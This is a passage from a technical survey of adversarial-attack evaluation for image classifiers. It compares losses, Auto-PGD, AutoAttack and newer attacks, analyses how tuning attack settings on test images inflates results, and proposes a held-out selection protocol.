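Croce and Hein demonstrated this on the CIFAR-10 network from the opening example, which Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided its scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy each time, on 1,000 test images with ε = 0.031. With the original scores, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the scores alone gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. On the full test set, an improved version of PGD left 79.67% of the images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a loss that does not depend on scale, so nearly 40 points of the network's apparent robustness came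 from the size of its scores.

### High loss without an error

Cross-entropy can also mislead an attack when its gradient is perfectly healthy, because it depends only on the probability of the correct label. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example with two possible outputs. With ten labels, it could look like this:

| Output | Correct label | Strongest wrong label | Cross-entropy | Result |
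|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | still correct |
| B | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | adversarial example |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example because a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. With K labels, an input is always classified correctly if its loss is below log 2 ≈ 0.69 and always misclassified if its loss is above log K. Between these limits, either result is possible. The upper limit is 2.30 for CIFAR-10 (10 labels) and 6.91 for ImageNet (1,000 labels), so the loss is a less reliable guide to misclassification when there are more labels.

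In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found altered images that the network classified correctly despite their having a higher loss than versions that fooled it. One altered CIFAR-10 image had a loss of 1.196, but the network still classified it correctly, giving 30% to the correct label and 20% to the runner-up. Another version of the same image fooled the network with a loss of only 1.057. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the researchers counted 190 images on which PGD with cross-entropy failed and the C&W attack, which uses the gap between scores, succeeded. PGD's versions of these images had a higher average loss than C&W's.

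These counts include only PGD's failures, so they don't show that cross-entropy is worse overall. In another of their tests, on a ResNet-34, 1.84% of the images were broken by PGD but not C&W, and 1.57% by C&W but not PGD. The two attacks were about equally strong there but failed on different images.

### Losses based on the gap between scores

The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is FMN's margin with the sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the network makes an error. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident, although extreme rescaling could still push it outside the range the computer can store.

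Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR) removes the dependence on scale:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the scores are 6 for the correct label and 4 and 1 for the next two, the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. Adding 100 to every score leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every score by 50 gives −100/250, which is still −0.4. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classification is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong. A higher loss doesn't always mean that the correct label has a smaller lead. If the third score falls from 1 to −4, the loss rises from −0.4 to −0.2, although the lead is still 2.

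For targeted attacks, the numerator uses the target class's score instead of the highest score among the incorrect classes, and the denominator is the highest score minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but divide all the scores by the gap between the top two, treating the gap as a constant when they compute the gradient. The second-highest label's probability is then always at least 1/e, or 37%, of the highest label's, so the gradient can't vanish. A refined version, T-MIFPE, also multiplies the scores by a factor t, recalculated at every iteration to minimise the worst-case rounding error. With only two labels, the best t would be about 1.28, and the useful part of the gradient would be only 4% larger than with t = 1. This fits the small gains Yu and colleagues measured over the simpler version.

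They compared these losses on 30 networks, with the same 100 iterations, momentum and gradually shrinking step size each time. These are the robust accuracies for four CIFAR-10 networks, named after their training methods:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
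| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

The first network is the one with the oversized scores. On YOPO and MMA, plain cross-entropy beat both the margin loss and DLR. With far less computation, T-MIFPE came within half a point of AutoAttack on the first three networks, but it fell more than seven points short on MMA. Target labels probably explain most of that gap. On another MMA network, Croce and Hein's targeted attack lowered robust accuracy from 50.26% to 41.74%.

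The margin loss was stronger than DLR on all 30 networks in this test, but Croce and Hein found DLR safer. In their comparison, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points better. The two tests used different networks and different ways of choosing the step size, so the best loss for one attack may not be the best for another.

### Auto-PGD

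Auto-PGD, which appears as APGD in AttackBench's rankings, leaves the user to choose only the number of iterations, N. In ℓ∞, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, which lets the attack explore the whole allowed region.
2. At each iteration, take an ordinary PGD step to find a proposed image. Move 75% of the way to it, add 25% of the previous iteration's movement, and project the result back into the allowed region. Remember the image with the highest loss so far.
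3. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size. For N = 100, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations.
4. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means fewer than 17 successful steps out of 22.
5. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since then. This catches an attack that goes round in circles, with many small rises and an occasional large fall.
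6. After any halving, return to the image with the highest loss and continue from there.

At ε = 8 levels, the step size starts at 16 levels and falls to an eighth of a level after seven halvings. Because the checkpoints depend on the number of iterations, N, a longer run explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The six versions combined three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. For each network, they compared Auto-PGD with whichever of the six did best:

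| Loss | Networks where Auto-PGD beat all six | Mean robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Mean robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step size ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

This is a demanding test, because an evaluator with a new network wouldn't know which of the six versions to use. The last column shows the version that was most often the best of the six. Auto-PGD beats that version by only one or two points on average, so its main benefit is that evaluators don't have to find the right step size for each network.

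Auto-PGD lost mainly on networks where a step size of 2ε worked best. With the margin and DLR losses, these were the only networks on which it lost by more than a point. Croce and Hein suspect gradient masking. If the gradient is unreliable, the large steps of a 2ε attack amount to a partly informed random search, which can do better than following the gradient in smaller steps. Auto-PGD also starts at 2ε but reduces its step size when the loss stops rising. On most of the other networks, 2ε was much worse than the smaller step sizes.

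### AutoAttack and its 2020 test

A single attack can fail badly on an unusual network, however well it sets its own step size. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks in AutoAttack:

| Attack | How it searches | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | follows the gradient, untargeted | one run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | follows the gradient | nine targets, 100 iterations each |
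| Targeted FAB | treats the boundary with the target label as flat and looks for the smallest change that crosses it | nine targets, 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | tries random changes and uses only the network's scores | one run of 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran it with the same settings on 49 networks from recent defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

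The test also showed how poorly each attack could perform on its own. On one network, Auto-PGD left 89.48% of the images correctly classified with cross-entropy loss and none with targeted DLR loss. On another, whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks. The largest gaps for the other three ranged from 59 to 89 points. Square Attack did best on all nine MNIST networks.

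Croce and Hein changed AutoAttack's settings for defences that add randomness to a network's outputs. They averaged 20 gradients per step, used untargeted losses, cut Square Attack to 1,000 iterations and left out FAB. In all nine tests of such defences, this version measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, in one case 9.92% instead of 47.6%.

### Where newer attacks do better

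AutoAttack is no longer the strongest standard attack on ordinary adversarially trained networks. The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues clearly beat it in ℓ2, and Liu and colleagues' SDM attack nearly matches it in ℓ∞ with 15–20% of the computation. SDM first lowers the probability of the correct label, then uses a different loss over several stages to concentrate probability on the strongest wrong label. On eight ResNet-34 networks, its success rate averaged 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate on all eight networks, by an average of 0.41 points.

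SDM's settings were chosen on two of the four defences in this test, which could inflate its success rates. The effect is probably small for long runs, because four ways of dividing 50 iterations into stages and cycles gave success rates that differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on any one network. With only 10 iterations, however, one division averaged 63.8% and another 67.2%.

SDM's advantage over Auto-PGD alone is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues ran SDM for 500 consecutive iterations but divided Auto-PGD's 500 into ten restarts of 50. In their test of short attacks, they divided Auto-PGD's 10 iterations into five restarts of two, which left almost no chance to adjust the step size. The restarts may largely explain Auto-PGD's weak results in that test, from which Liu and colleagues conclude that it performs poorly with little computation. SDM also loses its lead at larger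 perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, SDM broke 58.79% of the images at 8/255 and Auto-PGD broke 57.28%, but at 16/255 Auto-PGD broke 92.93% and SDM broke 92.63%.

Robey and colleagues' simpler attack, BETA, maximises the margin separately for every wrong label and keeps the best result. If each search found the true maximum, BETA would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. It gave nearly the same robust accuracies as AutoAttack on leading CIFAR-10 networks. Robey (2024) reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that BETA used 30 iterations and one restart, while AutoAttack's four attacks used 100 iterations and five restarts. BETA needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 but would need 999 on ImageNet.

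All these comparisons use networks whose gradients are reasonably useful for finding adversarial examples. Some later defences completely defeat AutoAttack and competing attacks, and breaking them requires an adaptive attack.

### Settings searched for each network

Preset settings make results from different laboratories comparable and give an evaluator little opportunity to favour one side, but they may be far from the best settings for a particular network. Mura and colleagues' HO-FMN instead searches for good settings of the minimum-norm attack FMN for each network.

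They first rebuilt FMN so that its parts are interchangeable. The user can choose among three losses (cross-entropy, margin and DLR) and three optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent can use either of two step-size schedules, and the other two optimisers, Adam and AdaMax, adapt their own steps. This gives 12 combinations, each with its own numerical settings, such as an initial step size between 8/255 and 10. For each combination, the search runs as follows:

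1. Try eight sets of values spread evenly across the permitted ranges, and record the median size of the adversarial changes that FMN finds with each.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts this median, and its own uncertainty, for values that the search has not tried.
3. Choose the next set of values where the model predicts a small median or is very uncertain.
4. Run FMN with these values and update the model. Stop after 32 trials in total and keep the values with the smallest median.

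Mura and colleagues ran the search for nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks, all robustly trained, and kept the three best combinations for each. They then measured robust accuracy at the customary ℓ∞ budgets on 1,000 images that they had not used in the search. The averages were:

| Attack | Nine CIFAR-10 networks | Three ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| FMN with its original settings | 68.1% | 61.7% |
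| Auto-PGD, better of cross-entropy and DLR | 65.7% | 60.2% |
| HO-FMN, top-ranked combination | 65.5% | 59.5% |
| HO-FMN, best of three combinations | 65.2% | not reported |

The top-ranked combination from the search beat FMN's original settings on all 12 networks, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Part of this gain comes from the change of loss, since gradient descent with the DLR loss and a schedule like the original one was among the three best combinations for every CIFAR-10 network.

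The evidence that HO-FMN beats Auto-PGD is weaker. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN won on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, but they picked the best of three combinations after measuring all three. The top-ranked combination alone won on four, tied on one and lost on four. It won on all three ImageNet networks, by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, or five to eleven images. HO-FMN used 384 trials per network to find its settings and Auto-PGD used none, so the result doesn't show that FMN is the better algorithm.

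The search minimised the median distance, whereas the final test counted successes at 8/255. The median distance was between about 11/255 and 13/255 on the CIFAR-10 networks. On the first network, the combination with the smallest median had the worst robust accuracy of the three best combinations. Some of the best combinations used step sizes at the edge of the permitted range (8/255 for four CIFAR-10 networks and 10 for one ImageNet network), so better values may lie outside it.

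Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN takes about 5 seconds to find minimum distances for 128 images, compared with 18 to 20 seconds for Auto-PGD with a five-step binary search. These times exclude tuning. One search of 32 trials took 263 seconds, so searching all 12 combinations would take about 53 minutes per network. That is worthwhile for someone planning to attack the same network many thousands of times, but hard to justify for a single small test.

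### Shortened tests under the same name

AutoAttack takes a lot of compute. On one large ImageNet network, Liu and colleagues needed 112 hours of GPU time for AutoAttack and about 3 hours for SDM. Researchers with less hardware often run a shortened version under the same name, so attacks reported as AutoAttack differ in strength.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026), a defence paper, discloses that it uses a reduced version of AutoAttack, with 25% of the CIFAR test images, 40 iterations instead of 100, and no FAB. Wang estimates that this makes robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, but argues that it doesn't affect the comparison between defences because every network was tested with the same attack.

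The argument holds only if the shorter attack weakens equally on every network. Wang could check this for the existing networks, which have leaderboard scores, but not for the new defence built on top of them. That defence includes a step that jumps abruptly between labels, which can make gradients unreliable, so Wang added attacks on smoother substitute models. Even so, the missing iterations might raise the new defence's score by more than half a point. Its reported improvements on CIFAR range from 0.4 to 5.6 points, and the smallest amounts to ten images out of 2,500.

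Wang left out FAB because it posed no threat to these networks. That may be true here, but in the 2020 test FAB was the strongest single attack in AutoAttack on five of the 49 networks. Readers can judge such omissions if a results table lists the attacks, iterations, targets and number of images instead of just the label "AutoAttack".

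## Why tuning on the test images flatters an attack

Settings change an attack's result so much that researchers usually try several and report the result from the best one. If they choose the setting on the evaluation images, the score overstates how well the attack would do with that setting on new images, though it is still valid evidence about the model.

### Measuring a model and comparing attacks

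A valid adversarial example shows that the model fails, no matter how many settings the attacker tried to find it. An evaluator measuring one model can therefore tune an attack on the evaluation images and keep the best result for each image. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automates this with A³, a program that searches combinations of known techniques for the strongest attack on each defence. A³ partly rediscovered some hand-designed adaptive attacks and improved on others.

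People compare attacks to learn which will work better on other images and other models. Suppose attack A beats attack B on 1,000 images, using a setting chosen because it did best on those same images. Part of A's score then comes from a chance fit to those images, and that part disappears on new ones.

Keeping the best result per image can still count as an attack if the evaluator reports all the runs. An attacker who has the weights can try 20 settings on any new image and keep whichever succeeds, so the result carries over to new images. But an evaluator can't fairly compare the result of 20 runs with a single run of another attack. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) tested its new attacks with eight settings and five repeats each, and kept the smallest adversarial change for each image. With only one setting, performance fell by only 4% with five repeats, but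 by 15–19% with a single repeat. Most of the benefit of the 40 runs therefore came from the repeats rather than the choice of setting.

Models that add fresh randomness to every classification are an exception to the rule that any success counts. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 attack settings, and each produces an altered image that such a model misclassifies one time in ten. If the evaluator checks each image once, the probability of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. An image that succeeds in this check will still fail nine times out of ten when the attacker submits it again. Carlini and colleagues advise attackers to repeat each step over several random draws, so that the finished image also fools the model on a new draw. The evaluator should then score the image on draws that the attack has not used.

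### The size of the selection effect

Suppose an attack has K settings that are all equally good, so that each would leave the same share p of an unlimited supply of images correctly classified. The evaluator runs each setting on the same n images. If these are a random sample, each measured robust accuracy has a standard error of

σ = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, σ is about 1.6 percentage points.

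The K scores scatter around p, and the evaluator reports the lowest. With this many images the scatter is close to a normal distribution. If the scores are independent, the lowest is on average m_K standard errors below p, where m_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables. All K variables lie below z with probability Φ(z)^K, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and so

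m_K = ∫ z · K φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz,

where φ is the normal density. For K = 20 the integral is about 1.87. The best of 20 settings therefore looks 1.87 × 1.58 ≈ 3.0 points stronger than it is, although none of them is better than the others.

Independence is unrealistic, because an image that is easy to attack with one setting is usually easy with the others. If the scores of any two settings have correlation ρ, we can write the score of setting k as

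p + σ( √ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · Z_k ),

where C is the same for every setting and Z_k is specific to setting k. C raises or lowers all the scores together and has no influence on which is lowest. The selection effect therefore shrinks to

m_K · σ · √(1 − ρ),

which is about 0.9 points for 20 settings and ρ = 0.9.

At a robust accuracy of 50%, a correlation of 0.9 means that two settings give different results on 5% of the images. Out of 1,000 images, each setting succeeds on 25 where the other fails. This is plausible, since the results of PGD and C&W, which use different losses, differed on 3.4% of the images in the ResNet-34 test by Liu and colleagues.

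The table gives the average overstatement in percentage points, for a robust accuracy of 50%:

| Settings tried | 1,000 images, independent scores | 1,000 images, ρ = 0.9 | 10,000 images, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

These figures assume that all settings are equally good, which makes them a worst case for a given K and ρ. Chance can't inflate the chosen setting's score more than it inflates the most inflated of the K scores, so real differences in quality can only reduce the average inflation. If one setting is ten points better than the rest, it will score highest on almost any sample, and its score will be nearly unbiased.

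The formula also assumes that the evaluator fixed the list of settings before seeing any scores. A search that uses earlier scores to propose new settings can adapt to peculiarities of the test images and may overstate the result by more than the table shows.

An effect of 0.9 points is nine images in 1,000, enough to decide a close comparison. Tuned FMN's narrow win over Auto-PGD on ImageNet is credible partly because Mura and colleagues tuned on separate images. No realistic number of settings could produce a ten-point lead through tuning on the test images alone.

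### Unequal tuning effort

Choosing settings on images outside the test set removes the benefit of luck, but an attack still has an advantage if its inventors tuned it more thoroughly than the attacks they compared it with.

Suppose two attacks each have 20 settings, whose true robust accuracies are scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The inventor of one attack uses its best setting, which leaves 46.3% of the images correctly classified on average, but runs the other attack with a typical setting, which leaves 50%. The 3.7-point lead comes entirely from tuning only one attack, and the inventor of the other could have reversed it by doing the same. The lead will still recur on new images, and a larger test set will not reduce it.

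Real attacks can lose much more than this. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, the C&W attack lost almost half its performance when its learning rate was ten times too high or too low. It also lost 16% when it had to use one setting for every model rather than a separate one for each. The paper's own attacks lost less than 15% when their main setting was wrong by a factor of 100. Tolerating poor settings helps users who lack the resources to tune, but it is different from being stronger at the best settings, and a single score against an untuned C&W would mix the two advantages.

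Some researchers do tune the rival attack. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) compares its new attack with an older one called Bandits, whose published settings were for untargeted attacks. For the targeted comparison, the researchers tried five values of one learning rate with four values of another and used the pair with the highest success rate. The chosen values were 10 and 100 times smaller than the published ones, so Bandits might have performed poorly with the published settings. Because the researchers picked the best of 20 results, any selection effect also favors Bandits, which makes a win over it more convincing.

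Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report how they chose an attack's settings as well as the settings themselves. Readers can't detect unequal tuning effort from the final values alone. A step size of 2/255 looks the same whether it was the first value tried or the best of 200.

### The same images and models in many papers

Selection also happens across papers. A researcher who never tunes on the test images may still adopt a default setting or build on a published idea because it did well on those images in someone else's experiment. *SORA* warns that repeated tuning on a narrow range of datasets can overfit the test data indirectly, even when each researcher uses proper validation images.

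Much of the work on transfer attacks, including the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, uses the same 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images. These images probably come from a 2017 contest that Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. The organisers collected new photographs so that participants would be unlikely to overfit to a well-known dataset. They released 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring. The standard set matches the development set in name and size. If the two sets are the same, researchers now test their attacks on images that the organisers released for tuning.

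Researchers have also kept using the same networks and settings. The team that won both attack tracks in 2017 built its untargeted attack on eight networks. Four years later, *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) tested its attack on seven networks, all from those eight. It also used the same 1,000 ImageNet validation images as an earlier paper to make the comparison fair. The winning attack ran for ten iterations, under a rule that allowed 500 seconds per 100 images, and the 2026 review still uses ten iterations for untargeted attacks.

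White-box attacks depend heavily on the networks that RobustBench makes public. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 30 ImageNet networks at 4/255, but only 20 CIFAR-10 networks at 0.5 in ℓ2. Developers who have tuned an ℓ2 attack on most of those 20 have few unfamiliar networks left to test it on. Carlini and colleagues point out that existing attacks and their default settings have been adapted only to existing defences, so there is a good chance they will do poorly on a new one.

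When two papers use the same images and networks, readers can compare their scores directly, and much of the sampling noise cancels in the difference. The table above suggests that reusing the images biases the results only slightly. Even if researchers had collectively tried 1,000 settings on the same 1,000 images, the best setting would look only about 1.6 points too strong at a correlation of 0.9.

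Reusing a handful of networks is more worrying, because adding images doesn't make up for having few networks. If one attack's lead over another varies between networks with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average lead over seven networks has a standard error of about 1.1 points, however many images are used. This calculation treats the seven networks as a random sample, but researchers have usually chosen networks that resemble one another.

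Researchers had mainly tested transfer attacks on convolutional networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) retested 12 attack methods on 18 models of four types. The ranking of the methods changed, and the attacks often transferred less well than earlier tests had suggested. This doesn't prove that anyone had overtuned, since a method can work on convolutional networks and fail on others for reasons unrelated to tuning.

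### Tuning a transfer attack on its victims

White-box attackers have the network and can tune on it as much as they like, but transfer attackers who tune on the victim break their own threat model by using outputs they are not supposed to have. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim except its training data. An evaluator who tries 20 step sizes and keeps the one that fools the victim most often gives the attacker much more information than that. Suya and colleagues mention an attacker who wants to get malware past a classifier they cannot query. Such an attacker would never learn which of the 20 step sizes worked.

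Using separate images for tuning doesn't close this leak, as an experiment in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) illustrates. The researchers noticed that a momentum attack transferred best partway through its run, which makes a comparison after the final iteration unfair to it. They therefore chose an iteration for each image i by looking at all the other images:

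t_i = the iteration t at which the attack fools the victim on the largest share of images j ≠ i.

They then scored image i at iteration t_i. Since no image influences its own stopping point, the images cause hardly any selection effect. But the rule requires the victim's label for every image at every iteration. With 1,000 images and 100 iterations, that would take 100,000 queries, or 100 per image, almost as many as the query-based Hybrid-Square attack needed. The rule applies equally to the competing attacks, but it measures how well each would transfer if someone told the attacker when to stop.

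Li and colleagues tuned their attacks on 500 separate images, but against the same ten victim networks they used in their main test. When they repeated the test on 15 other networks, the general conclusions held, but the strongest attack changed from SE with a DeiT surrogate to LinBP with a ConvNeXt surrogate. This change is weak evidence of overfitting, because the two attacks had been only 0.2 points apart on the original victims.

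### What experiments have measured

To measure this effect directly, researchers could tune the same attack twice, once on the evaluation images and once on separate images, and compare the two chosen settings on the evaluation images. Few such experiments seem to have been published. The closest evidence comes from the training of ordinary classifiers and from attacks tuned on some networks and tested on others.

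Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this effect for training settings. They used five image and text tasks with eight networks each, and ran 30 repetitions for every combination. In each repetition, they trained with 30 random settings, then picked the best setting once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, picking by test accuracy raised the reported test accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on average. On RTE, a text task with fewer than 3,000 examples, the increase was between 1.3 and 2.8 points.

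When one network was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, it overtook at least one of them in 18 of 40 cases. When all of them were, this happened in only two cases, both between networks that were statistically indistinguishable. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that test-tuned results can reasonably be compared with one another, though they don't want the practice to become normal. The same logic applies to attacks. If two attacks are each tuned over 20 similar settings on the same images, both look about 0.9 points too strong in the example above, and their ranking mostly stays the same. If only one is tuned this way, the measured difference between them is off by about 0.9 points.

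The CIFAR-10 figures may not carry over to attacks. Those networks were about 92–95% accurate, and a score near 95% has less than half the standard error of a score near 50%, a common level of robust accuracy. Attack settings may also be more closely correlated than separately trained networks, which would reduce the effect. Fregonara and colleagues used random search, and they note that methods that learn from earlier trials could overfit more.

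Xia, Li and Li (2021) ran the most informative test for attacks in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*. They searched for new PGD loss functions using genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates formulas and keeps the best. Each search ran for 50 generations of 100 formulas and scored them on 1,000 images. On the ten networks used for the searches, the best new losses lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the best hand-made loss did. Selection may account for part of this gain. They repeated the search 15 times on each of six networks, and 25 of these 90 searches failed to beat the hand-made losses.

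Xia and colleagues then simplified five of the formulas and tried them on seven other CIFAR-10 networks. Across five losses, two attacks and three perturbation budgets, only three of the 210 scores were worse than the best hand-made result, all of them on one network at 12/255. At 8/255, all five losses beat the hand-made ones on all seven networks, so the advantage did not depend on choosing the best loss after seeing the results. This is good evidence that the losses had not merely adapted to the networks used in the search. It is weaker evidence that they had not adapted to the images, because Xia and colleagues do not state which 1,000 images they used, and these may be among the 10,000 test images.

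*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) changed the dataset between training and testing as well. It trained a version of Square Attack on a single CIFAR-10 network to choose its random changes more efficiently. On robust networks for CIFAR-100, the trained version lowered robust accuracy by about 3 points more than the original at every query budget from 500 to 5,000. If this advantage had come from a chance fit to the CIFAR-10 images, it should have disappeared on CIFAR-100.

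## Choosing attack settings on held-out images

An evaluator can avoid the selection effect by choosing each attack's settings on one set of images and scoring the attack on another. The following protocol does this and also gives every attack the same tuning effort:

1. Fix the threat model, the networks and the computation. Write down the norm, ε, the attacker's goal and access, and the number of passes or queries per image.
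2. Reserve selection images and evaluation images with no image in common, and record their file names.
3. List the settings to search for each attack, and give every attack the same number of trials. Use one trial for its published default settings.
4. Write down the rule for choosing the best trial, including how to break ties.
5. Run every trial on the same selection images, with the computation allowed in the final test. Apply the rule and freeze the chosen settings.
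6. Run each attack once on the evaluation images. Check every success with a fresh pass through the network, and measure the size of the change.
7. Report the settings tried and chosen, the seeds, and the result for every image.

Giving each attack the same number of trials can still favour attacks with few settings. Twenty trials cover the range of a single step size densely, but testing every combination of two values for five settings takes 32. Including each attack's published defaults among the trials limits this disadvantage, because the chosen settings then do at least as well as the defaults on the selection images. Any earlier versions of a new attack that its developers tried and dropped also count as trials.

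Attacks can need different settings for different amounts of computation. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* describes a version of Square Attack trained with 1,000 queries per image. On 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered robust accuracy more than the better of two hand-designed versions did, by an average of 3.9 points at 1,000 queries but only 0.4 points at 5,000. Part of the drop in its advantage is unrelated to tuning, since the versions have less room to differ once each has broken most of the images it can. Even so, an evaluator who plans to use 5,000 queries should tune with 5,000.

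The selection rule must identify a single best setting. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) chose its ImageNet settings for the highest success rate and the smallest changes, averaged over ten images. This rule doesn't determine which setting to choose if one succeeds more often while another makes smaller changes. With only ten images, each image also accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate.

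The trials should also use the same images. Mura and colleagues reserved 4,096 CIFAR-10 test images for tuning, in 32 batches of 128, and ran 32 trials on 128 images each, so each trial probably had its own batch. If so, a setting could score best because its batch was easier to attack, although their search method allows for noisy measurements.

Shirian and colleagues followed most of this protocol in their study of ℓ1 attacks. They fixed the rule first (take the tightest cap that keeps 95% of the uncapped success) and froze the chosen caps before running further tests. However, they chose the caps on the same images they used for their reported results. For APGD-ℓ1 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the chosen cap kept 651 of 682 successes. The rule required at least 648, so four fewer successes would have ruled that cap out.

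### Where the selection images can come from

Training images are plentiful, and tuning an attack on them leaves the whole test set for the final score, but the network has already fitted them. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks on these images, so its robust accuracy is usually higher on them than on new ones. This gap can keep growing after robust accuracy on new images has begun to fall, a problem called robust overfitting. To limit it, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of defences, chose among versions of a network by their accuracy on 1,024 validation images altered by PGD.

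The best attack settings may differ between training images and new ones, because networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on, and high confidence shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Tuning on training images could thus lead an evaluator to choose the margin or DLR loss where cross-entropy would work better on new images.

Published attacks tuned on training images are hard to find. Mura and colleagues took their selection images from the test set. For the trained Square Attack, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10's training images as a practice target, but the attack was then tuned on 1,000 test images, which were left out of the evaluation. An evaluator could instead train a network on 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, tune the attack on the 5,000 that network has not seen, and keep the whole test set for the evaluation. This requires a training run,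 and the settings then come from a different network than the ones in the final test.

Reserving test images is simpler and usually reduces precision only slightly. Setting aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images raises the standard error of the final score by about 5%. Reserving 200 of the 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images common in work on transfer attacks raises it by 12%. Scores on the remaining images are not directly comparable with published scores on the full set, so the evaluator has to recompute the competing attacks' scores on the same images.

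The number of selection images determines how small a difference between settings the evaluator can detect. If two settings give different results on a share q of the images, the measured difference between them over n images has a standard error of about

√(q/n).

For q = 5% and n = 1,000, this is 0.7 percentage points. An evaluator will therefore often pick the worse of two settings that are half a point apart, but this makes the result only half a point worse. A thousand images are enough to rule out bad settings, though not always to identify the best one.

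Testing on separate networks shows whether the settings also work on defences that were not used in the tuning. Scionis and colleagues held out networks in this way when they built their ensembles. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) makes the split part of the tuning. It trains an attack's update rule on a collection of defences, randomly divided into two groups in each round, and rewards changes to the rule that help against both groups.

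The held-out networks have to resemble those the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. Li and colleagues compared two ways of preparing the surrogate for a transfer attack, MoreBayesian and RFA. MoreBayesian was much stronger on 15 ordinary victim networks that they had not used for tuning, reducing average accuracy to 47.13%, compared with 62.08% for RFA. RFA was stronger on three adversarially trained victims, where average accuracy was 86.37%, compared with 92.97% for MoreBayesian. This reversal is probably because RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate.

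### How the GRS attack got its settings

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) separates selection from evaluation by both images and networks. It introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), an attack that may change at most k pixels of an image but can give each one any colour. GRS runs as follows:

1. Change k random pixels to random colours.
2. Compute the gradient. Choose some changed pixels to restore and the same number of new pixels to change, favouring those that the gradient ranks highly.
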